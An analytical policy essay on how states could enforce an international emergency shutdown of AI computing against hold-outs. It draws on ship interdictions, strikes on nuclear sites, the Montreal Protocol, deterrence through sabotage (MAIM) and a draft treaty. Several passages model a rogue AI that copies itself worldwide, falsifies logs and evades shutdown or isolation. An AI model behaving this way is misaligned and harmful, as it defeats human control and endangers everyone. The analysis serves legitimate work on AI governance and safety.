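In autumn 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a ship called the *BBC China* was carrying parts to Libya for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had made the parts at a factory in Malaysia and sent them through Dubai.

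The ship belonged to a German company but flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign a boarding agreement with the United States until 2010. The Americans and British asked the German government for help, the Germans asked the company, and the company voluntarily diverted the ship to Taranto in southern Italy. It was then less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. In early October, officials at Taranto removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts.

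Officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said the search had missed another container of more advanced parts on the same ship, Arms Control Today reported. The seized consignment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, and the first three had presumably got through.

American officials soon presented the seizure as the Initiative's great success. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said that it had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. But John Wolf, then in charge of nonproliferation at the State Department, later told Boese that the operation was "separate" and had grown out of earlier work against Khan's network. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, wrote that it had "almost nothing to do" with the Initiative. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who negotiated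 with Libya, disagreed and credited the Initiative with getting the ship into harbour. By May 2005 Rice was calling the Initiative only the "framework for action".

Tobey's answer seems the most sensible. He thinks governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the Initiative made this easier because Germany and Italy, as founding members, had already committed to help. Germany and other countries had intercepted such shipments before 2003, so the case is weak evidence that interceptions need the Initiative to succeed.

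Officials also disagreed about how much the seizure contributed to Libya's disarmament. John Bolton, then responsible for arms control at the State Department, called its role "major, perhaps dispositive". According to the Arms Control Association, a senior American intelligence official said the seizure had not triggered the disarmament because talks were already under way, and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, stressed diplomacy.

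The order of events supports a view between these. Libya approached Britain in March 2003, more than six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain why it wanted to talk. But when the ship was seized, Libya had not agreed to let weapons experts in. On 7 October a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence from the ship, and they agreed to a visit that began on 19 October. They kept hiding parts of the nuclear programme until the Americans and British produced more evidence in late November. Libya publicly renounced its weapons on 19 December.

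The seizure thus seems to have worked mainly by making concealment look hopeless. Discretion helped too. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif later said the quiet handling had convinced his father the Americans did not intend to humiliate him. Even so, Gaddafi secretly kept several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which Libya's interim government found after his overthrow in 2011.

### What the Security Council added

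In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every state, including those outside the Initiative. It requires governments to secure materials for weapons of mass destruction, outlaw trafficking in them by private groups, and enforce effective border and export controls. These laws give port officials grounds to seize cargo, but the resolution does not authorise anyone to stop a foreign ship at sea. American drafts had called on states to interdict shipments if necessary, but China objected, and the final text asks them only to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

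The Council went further against North Korea. In 2006 it banned North Korean missile exports, a prohibition that did not exist at the time of the *So San* case. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect suspect North Korean cargo and required them to seize any banned items they found. Inspection on the high seas still requires the flag state's consent, but a flag state that refuses must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection. Later resolutions extended these powers.

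The Belize agreement proved useful in May 2011, when an American destroyer caught up with the *Light*, a Belizean-flagged ship with a North Korean crew that was suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize gave permission to board, but the captain refused. The Americans did not force their way aboard, and the ship eventually turned back for home. Naval pressure continues, with a New Zealand task group completing a three-month deployment in support of the sanctions in 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*.

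### Who stays outside and what gets through

In 2018 China, Pakistan and South Africa were still outside the Initiative, and India only observed its exercises. Russia had doubted that the Initiative was legal but joined in 2004. China's absence leaves a particularly large gap, because cargo can travel from North Korea to Pakistan across Chinese territory without entering any member state.

Government ships and aircraft are exempt as well. In the summer of 2002 a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea, and the Initiative could not have stopped it. A country along the route could have closed its airspace to the plane, but only if it knew or suspected what the plane was carrying. The boarding agreements also cover only ships in commercial or private use. The coalition is therefore more effective against smugglers who use ordinary shipping companies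 than against states that carry their own weapons.

Nobody outside government can say what share of shipments the Initiative stops, because members keep most of the details secret and nobody has published a credible count of the shipments that got through. In May 2005, Rice claimed 11 successful operations in nine months. Robert Joseph, Bolton's successor, claimed roughly two dozen for the year to April 2006, and in July 2006 he said the Initiative had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. The Congressional Research Service says that some of the interceptions might have happened without the Initiative, and that a rise in interceptions could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence.

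Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, called counting interceptions a "bizarre measure of success", because the Initiative also makes smuggling harder. If smugglers give up, there is nothing to seize, so a low count could mean that the coalition was deterring trade or missing most of it. The secrecy that helped with Gaddafi makes it harder to tell which is true.

### From ships to chips

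A coalition could use the same methods to intercept AI chips on their way to a hold-out state, because smugglers mostly rely on commercial carriers and false paperwork, as Khan's network did. A training run on 100,000 chips would need 12,500 eight-chip servers. Moving them would take many shipments, any of which might expose the buyer and the route. But running one copy of a large model takes only two such servers, and a search that misses one container in six would let through far more than that.

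Like a ban on new chips, interception can limit the hardware a hold-out state adds but does not affect the chips it already has.

Model weights are much harder to intercept than chips. By 2018 the Initiative's members had discussed "intangible technology transfer", the movement of know-how and data without physical cargo. A one-terabyte model takes about two and a quarter hours to send at one gigabit per second, a speed many offices have, and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Belize, by comparison, has up to four hours to acknowledge and answer a boarding request. Libya's suppliers had to replace whatever they lost at Taranto, but someone sending weights keeps the original and can easily try again if the transfer is blocked. The sender can also encrypt the file and split it across several routes.

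A finished data centre does not pass through other states' waters or ports, so no state along a route can step in if the host refuses to act. Outsiders can press the host, cut the site's connections or, at the extreme, attack the site. Advance consent is also less useful for data centres than for ships. A naval crew alongside a suspect ship needs only permission, so if the flag state has consented in advance, the crew can act even when that state does not reply. If a host government does not reply, foreign officials may have nobody near the data centre, and would need local police and engineers, or a shutoff they could operate from abroad. Agreeing would also require the host to give up far more than Panama does when it allows a brief search of a foreigner's ship.

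The *BBC China* case suggests that when a host state is unresponsive, a coalition can ask the owner instead. Germany had no authority over the ship, which flew Antigua's flag, but it could ask the German company that owned it. Washington could similarly ask the big American cloud companies to switch off machines they own in other countries. This would work only if the company agreed and the rogue AI had not taken over the company's control systems. It would not affect hardware owned by the hold-out government.

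Inspectors would also need more than the host's permission to enter a data centre. The Spanish sailors found the cargo they were looking for on the *So San* but had to let the ship go because no law prohibited the cargo. Inspectors who found a rogue AI could likewise be unable to stop it if no rule obliged the owner to switch it off.

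## Acting against a state that refuses

One state's refusal prevents an emergency stop only if nobody else can make up for it. If an outsider could disable the hold-out state's computing, the weakest-link problem would become a best-shot problem, in which success depends on the strongest willing state rather than the least willing one.

Outsiders could cut the hold-out's network connections, sabotage its systems or bomb its data centres. How much of its computing they must disable depends on the danger threshold. Suppose the hold-out has 10% of the world's AI computing and everyone else has shut down completely. Outsiders would have to disable just over half of the hold-out's machines if the threshold is 5% of the world total, and just over nine-tenths if it is 1%. If a single copy of a rogue AI is dangerous, they could fail by missing 13 suitable chips.

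### Cutting the hold-out's connections

Isolation does the least damage, and states can reverse it if the alarm proves false. It may keep a rogue AI out of the hold-out state or, if the AI is already there, stop it from attacking or renting machines elsewhere. It is much less effective against a government that is training a forbidden model on its own chips, because the work can continue without foreign connections.

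Cutting a hold-out off from the internet requires every state and company that controls one of its links to take part. North Korea's few internet connections run through China and Russia, so the United States would need both countries' help to close them. Most countries have far more connections, including undersea cables, land lines and satellites. If five neighbours control a hold-out's links, and each is independently 90% likely to close its own, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. A single refusal can therefore defeat isolation, just as it can defeat the shutdown itself, although the neighbours may be easier to persuade because closing a link would disrupt them less than shutting down their own computing.

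### What the United States could try alone

The hardest case is a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three responses that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It leaves out strikes on power and computing sites because Vermeer thought they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

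The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks this makes sense only if four assumptions hold:

- The pulse would damage enough of the hardware the AI needs. Buildings shield electronics, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons. In Vermeer's rough example, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.
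- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, although the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but it would still cripple services that people depend on. The United States would have to gain control of network operators, many of them abroad, or physically disconnect a system with many spare routes. The plan would fail if the AI could communicate without the parts of the internet that exist for human convenience, which Vermeer thinks a capable AI might manage. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that work without the internet.

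The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread and use up the computing that the rogue AI needs. Others would find and delete its copies. This second kind might need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, in which case their makers could lose control of them too. Governments could give them whole data centres, though, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they remain highly speculative.

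Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis so that they can coordinate more localized measures. If one state acted alone, a global pulse or internet shutdown would also harm cooperating countries as much as the one that refused. So once an AI has spread worldwide, even the strongest state probably cannot make up for another state's refusal to cooperate.

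### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Stopping one government's project is a narrower task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting.

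*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, openly launch cyberattacks against it, bomb its data centres or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

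For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to manage this, because leading projects need huge data centres and AI companies have weak security. Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Rivals who count chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in algorithms, such as the one that let the Chinese company DeepSeek surprise American officials in January 2025. Counting can also cause false alarms. For example, Washington might see China stockpiling chips to expand its ordinary cloud services, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and prepare to sabotage it.

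Governments also have to know which activities to look for. Hendrycks proposes that states treat fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors, as a line that a rival must not cross. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this line comes too late and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow them. Abecassis calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

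Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They add that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but states would still be unable to reliably deter projects they cannot see.

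A state that finds a dangerous project must then be able to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no data centre above ground can withstand modern missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than defeat it, because developers save earlier versions of a model and can restart from them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. At the same success rate, an attack on a hold-out's chips would leave 89% of them running. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other's.

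Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it only delayed a project. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid attack. Delay is more useful against a training project than against a rogue AI, which could use the extra days to copy itself. Better protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

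In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would attack even if they could. They point out that training an AI model is normal and legal, unlike bombing another country's data centre. China's leaders might not recognise that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, or might accept that risk rather than start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger. They note that security agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

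*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, concludes that war over advanced AI is unlikely. It also finds that a state that did attack would more likely be trying to keep its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on states that are behind to restrain the leader.

The last requirement is that the state building the AI believes the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A country that threatened to sabotage American data centres might therefore seem to be bluffing. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

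Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage has a 60% chance of ruining the project, the government expects a net gain of 30, so it carries on. It would give up only if the chance of ruin were above 90%. The rival could turn the expected gain into a loss of 20 by adding a punishment worth 50, such as attacks on other industries or on military bases. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need such punishments, and they are also the most likely way for it to start a war.

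Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can make its threat believable by starting with mild sabotage and gradually escalating. Each step would show its resolve and give the other side a chance to stop. This seems plausible over several months, but an emergency stop may leave time for only one or two steps.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making AI programmes harder to attack instead. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry so that no rival could destroy it in a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want a more resilient industry. Such measures could make war less likely, but they conflict with preparing for an emergency stop, because hidden and dispersed data centres would be harder to shut down if a rogue AI were running in them.

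### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries enforcing a halt to AI development should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". No government has done this to stop an AI project, but several have bombed nuclear sites to stop a weapons programme. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

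| Target | What the attack destroyed | What the state rebuilt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | A French-built reactor that was not yet running | Not the reactor; Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium | Inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor that was close to completion | No known replacement | Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate |
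| Enrichment sites, Iran, June 2025 | Most of Iran's known enrichment capacity | Unknown; satellites have seen work at the bombed sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the raid made matters worse, because Iraq had no organised weapons programme before it and a large secret one afterwards. Others think the raid caused a valuable delay. In 1991, American and allied aircraft missed much of the new programme because their planners did not know where it was.

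Syria is the most encouraging case. It had one reactor, built with North Korean help that it could not easily replace. Israel kept quiet about the raid, so President Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened and did not have to retaliate to save face. Even this quick success came about six months after Israel obtained photographs of the reactor.

The attack on Iran was far larger. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June 2025, the day before the war began, and inspectors have never seen it. According to Michigan Public (2025), a preliminary US intelligence report estimated that the American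 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's three main sites, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the intelligence report as low-confidence.

The uranium itself may have survived. When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the IAEA's usual yardstick. In September 2026 the IAEA still could not establish how much was left or where it was, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Diplomats said in early 2026 that a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored some of it seemed largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported in February that satellite images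 showed regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but that inspectors did not know its purpose.

The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment but lost track of the material that worried them most. Before the war, inspectors regularly visited Iran's main enrichment plants. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

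Like a nuclear reactor, a large training site is expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. Model weights are like the uranium, except that a government could copy them to another site in minutes. If a state that refused had 10,000 chips, a strike that destroyed 99% of them would in practice end a training run, but the remaining 100 could still run seven copies of a large model.

States also have less time to act against a rogue AI. The *response window* is the time in which other states can still respond effectively to a detected defection. If a rogue AI doubles its copies every day, a strike that takes six days to prepare will face 64 times as many copies as when preparation began. Six months of preparation, as in Syria, would be far too long.

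### Why a nuclear-armed hold-out is different

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An attack on China's data centres today would risk Chinese nuclear retaliation, which was not possible before that test.

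Suppose a government thinks an alarm is 30% likely to be real and that, if it is, a strike would have a 50% chance of averting the catastrophe. The strike then has a 15% chance of averting a catastrophe. If the government considers nuclear war equally bad, it should strike only if it thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 15%. The refusing state can make the same calculation, and it can lower the value of striking by casting doubt on the alarm or dispersing its chips.

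A state without nuclear weapons may still be too dangerous to attack. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, and the United States negotiated instead. A weak state that refuses to cooperate may also have a nuclear-armed ally.

Force is therefore hardest to use against the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing. It is easier to use against a weak state but often achieves less. A weak state's few chips are not enough to undermine a halt to large training runs, and a strike might miss the handful needed to run a finished model. Bombing makes the most sense when a weak state has gathered enough chips for a dangerous training run at one known site.

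Cutting off a nuclear-armed hold-out's new chips and rented computing would carry less risk of war, but would leave it with the chips it already has at home.

### When many states can act

An emergency stop that needs every state's cooperation can fail because one government doubts the alarm, while a strike that any state can carry out alone goes ahead as soon as one government is convinced. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this second problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Even if every government means well and judges the evidence reasonably carefully, the one that most overestimates the danger will decide for all of them.

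The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of states able to carry one out. If each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless incident for an emergency that justifies an attack, the chance that at least one attacks is 23% with five states and 64% with twenty. As cyberattacks become cheaper, more states may be able to sabotage a foreign data centre, so having more willing enforcers could make everyone less safe.

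A government can partly correct for this by asking why nobody else has acted. If nine other capable states have seen the same evidence and held back, the tenth should suspect that it has made a mistake. But their inaction is weak evidence of a mistake if they have not seen the same information, or if each is waiting for another state to bear the consequences of attacking. Fear of being attacked first can also override caution. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side wants to strike first because it expects the other to strike. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier essay.

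Hendrycks and colleagues list "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. These would let several states disable a project together. How safe this would be depends on how many states have to agree. The table assumes five states, each with a 5% chance of misreading a harmless incident as an emergency and a 90% chance of recognising a real one.

| States that must agree | Chance of acting on a harmless incident | Chance of acting in a real emergency |
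|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 99% |
| All five | Almost zero | 59% |

If only 5% of suspicious incidents are real emergencies, about four in five attacks under the first rule would be mistakes, compared with about one in fifty under the three-state rule. Requiring all five states to agree prevents almost every mistake, but it brings back the weakest-link problem, and a hold-out among the five could veto an attack on itself.

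These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same logs and a rogue AI has falsified them, a majority vote offers little protection. States would do better to collect evidence separately before comparing it. They could also require fewer votes for steps they can easily undo, such as briefly blocking traffic from a suspect data centre, than for steps they can't, such as bombing it.

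A joint switch would work only if the refusing state had let others install it in its data centres beforehand. Even then, a government that lost the vote could attack alone. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but accepts that a promise would not be enough because they trust each other too little. The promise would also need an exception for action both had agreed to in advance, or it could protect a rogue AI.

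## Treaty terms agreed before the emergency

A state that would refuse a shutdown during an emergency may agree beforehand to terms that make refusing less attractive. Before an emergency, few governments know whether they would be asking for a shutdown or carrying one out, so terms that are fair to both sides are easier to accept. The United States and China are exceptions, because both can be fairly sure that any large shutdown would involve their own hardware.

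As before, a state complies if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of stopping plus the advantage it gives up. Each of the six terms in the table changes a different part of that calculation.

| Treaty term | Reason for refusing that it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force only after enough states join | Doubt about the others | Members can still break their word later |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Hope of a lead | Hardware the outsider already has; doubt about the alarm |
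| Payments to reluctant members | Wish to be paid; lack of staff or equipment | A lead worth more than the payment; doubt about the alarm |
| Agreed triggers | Doubt about the alarm | Hidden or falsified evidence; hope of a lead |
| Consent to outside action | Inability to act, or to answer in time | Deliberate resistance |
| Penalties fixed in advance | Hope of a lead | Inability to act; doubt that anyone will impose them |

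### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined several of these terms. Governments used it to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, and almost every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it. No government therefore risked giving up CFCs almost alone. A treaty for an emergency stop to AI computing would need a different threshold. By most counts the United States has more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing, so it could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself. If 5% of the world's computing were enough to cause a catastrophe, members would have to hold more than 95%.

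A threshold that requires every named state to ratify gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade between members and outsiders in CFCs and some products containing them. *An International Climate Success Story*, a blog post from the Climate Leadership Council, argues that this removed the competitive advantage of staying out. Suppose there are 20 countries, and each loses 10 by giving up CFCs and 1 for every country it can no longer trade with. If five others have joined, a country loses 24 by joining (10 from giving up CFCs and 14 in trade) and 5 by staying out. If 15 others have joined, it loses 14 by joining and 15 by staying out. A treaty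 that started with five members would probably collapse, but one that took effect only once 16 countries had joined would draw in the rest.

In 1990 members added a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the fund and the trade limits led India to join. India had planned to make and use more CFCs, but by 1992 its potential export market was shrinking because members could not trade with it, and money from the fund was promised to cover the change. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the Protocol's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. In his view, the trade limits and the fund made joining worthwhile even for countries that cared little about ozone.

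A rival explanation is that CFCs were cheap to replace. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some electronics firms saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. The country would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that figures like these explain why the United States supported this treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

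Cheap substitutes explain the behaviour of the rich countries well. They explain India's less well, because India expected to profit from CFCs until the treaty changed the terms. Substitutes, trade limits and payments all arrived within a few years of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the trade limits and payments probably mattered most for the last countries to join.

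If the Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because complying cost little, the same treaty terms would achieve less for AI, because there is no cheap substitute for the computing that an emergency stop would switch off. Governments could lower the cost by letting hospitals and businesses move to older models on machines that investigators had already checked.

The ozone layer also withstood some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery, and the setback to the ozone layer was small. A rogue AI that ran for five years could do far more damage.

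### When an agreement over a weakest-link good adds anything

Montreal protected a good that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, work out what a treaty can add when the smallest effort decides the result. In their model, country i has the payoff:

Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ)

Here qᵢ is the country's own contribution and Q is the level everyone enjoys. Benefits rise with Q at a constant or falling rate, and costs rise with qᵢ at a constant or rising rate. At least one of the two must be curved, so each country has a single preferred level.

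Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the contribution that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no country would gain by joining or leaving.

If the countries are identical, every possible agreement is stable, but none changes the outcome because all the countries prefer the same level and reach it without a treaty. However, Caparrós and Finus assume that countries always settle on the best available equilibrium. The large groups in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments had identical payoffs and fell to the worst one. A treaty among identical states could therefore still be valuable if it convinced each one that the others would act.

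If the countries differ and cannot pay one another, no agreement that raises the level is stable, because the least willing country prefers a lower level and does better by leaving. If members can pay one another, at least one stable agreement raises both the level and the countries' total payoff.

Suppose two countries gain 2 and 6 from each unit of the good, and contributing q units costs each of them q²/2. Without an agreement, the level is 2, which the less willing country prefers, and the payoffs are 2 and 10. The combined payoff is highest at a level of 4, where the countries would get 0 and 16. The less willing country would refuse this, but if its partner pays it 4, the payoffs become 4 and 12, and both are better off than without an agreement.

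Payments cannot keep every worthwhile agreement stable. Caparrós and Finus find that, among groups with the same average ratio of benefits to costs, those with the most stable agreements gain least from them. The table applies their model to two groups of three countries, with the same costs as before.

| | Two reluctant countries, one keen | One reluctant country, two keen |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per unit to each country | 3, 3 and 6 | 2, 5 and 5 |
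| Level without an agreement | 3 | 2 |
| Level if all three agree | 4 | 4 |
| Gain in total payoff | 1.5 | 6 |
| Can payments keep all three in? | Yes | No |

In the second group, either keen country could leave and let the other pay the reluctant one. The remaining two would still reach a level of 3.5, which would give the country that left a payoff of 11.4. To stay, the keen countries would need 11.4 each and the reluctant one 2, a total of 24.8, but the full agreement produces only 24. An agreement between one keen country and the reluctant one is stable, though, and secures 5.6 of the possible gain of 6, with the other keen country benefiting without paying.

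This suggests that, in a stop, Washington and Beijing might each wait for the other to pay a reluctant host. A treaty could settle their shares in advance. It could also fix how to calculate a host's costs, as Montreal's fund did, so that no government could name its own price during the emergency. However, the result applies to a good that can be supplied in varying amounts. If a stop either works or fails, a keen state that leaves may have no partial success to benefit from, which makes it easier to keep in the agreement.

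### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). The proposed treaty's 15 articles describe a halt to dangerous AI development that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing. It would also require members to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and open it to monitoring.

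The draft sets no minimum number of members before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead and nearly everyone else to follow. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. An explicit rule that neither country had to stop until the other had joined would have little downside and would address the fear of stopping alone.

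**Outsiders.** Only members could own or run large amounts of AI hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, but would normally approve chip sales to one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need American and Chinese consent, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest members could ban this too.

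Like Montreal's trade limits, these rules make joining more attractive as membership grows. They are narrower than carbon tariffs would be, since a few companies make almost all the chips. They would be much weaker against the United States or China, because the coalition would lose much of its control over supply if either stayed out. The draft has no equivalent of Montreal's fund, so its main reward for joining is access to chips, which is a poor reward for a state that mainly wants them for uses the treaty forbids.

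**Violators.** A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either could block a ruling against itself.

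However, any member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without the council's approval, and the council would review them afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it, as long as it was proportionate and aimed only at stopping superintelligence. This commitment goes much further than the ship-boarding agreements, under which a flag state consents to a brief search. It might restrain a weak state's allies, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked would probably decide for itself whether the attack was proportionate. The clause would also let the most alarmed member act for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse described earlier.

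**Withdrawal.** A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, but under this clause it would be openly breaking the treaty if it did.

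The draft treaty is much better suited to halting training than to stopping a rogue AI. The body that runs the treaty could order a pause in training if it saw worrying behaviour, and could change some limits immediately for 30 days. But one copy of a large model needs only about 13 H100s, which is below the threshold of 16 at which members must declare them. The five days allowed for an explanation would also be far too long if the AI was spreading. Members could skip the slower steps in an emergency, but Protective Actions apply to work aimed at superintelligence, so they might not cover a weaker AI that was merely copying itself. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control the running of models, using more invasive methods.

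### Triggers, drafts and drills

A trigger is an event that members agree in advance will set off a stop. Numerical limits make good triggers for training, because a run either exceeds the permitted computing or does not. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 150-kiloton cap that the United States and the Soviet Union put on underground nuclear tests in 1974. No single number shows that an AI has escaped, so a trigger for a rogue AI would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

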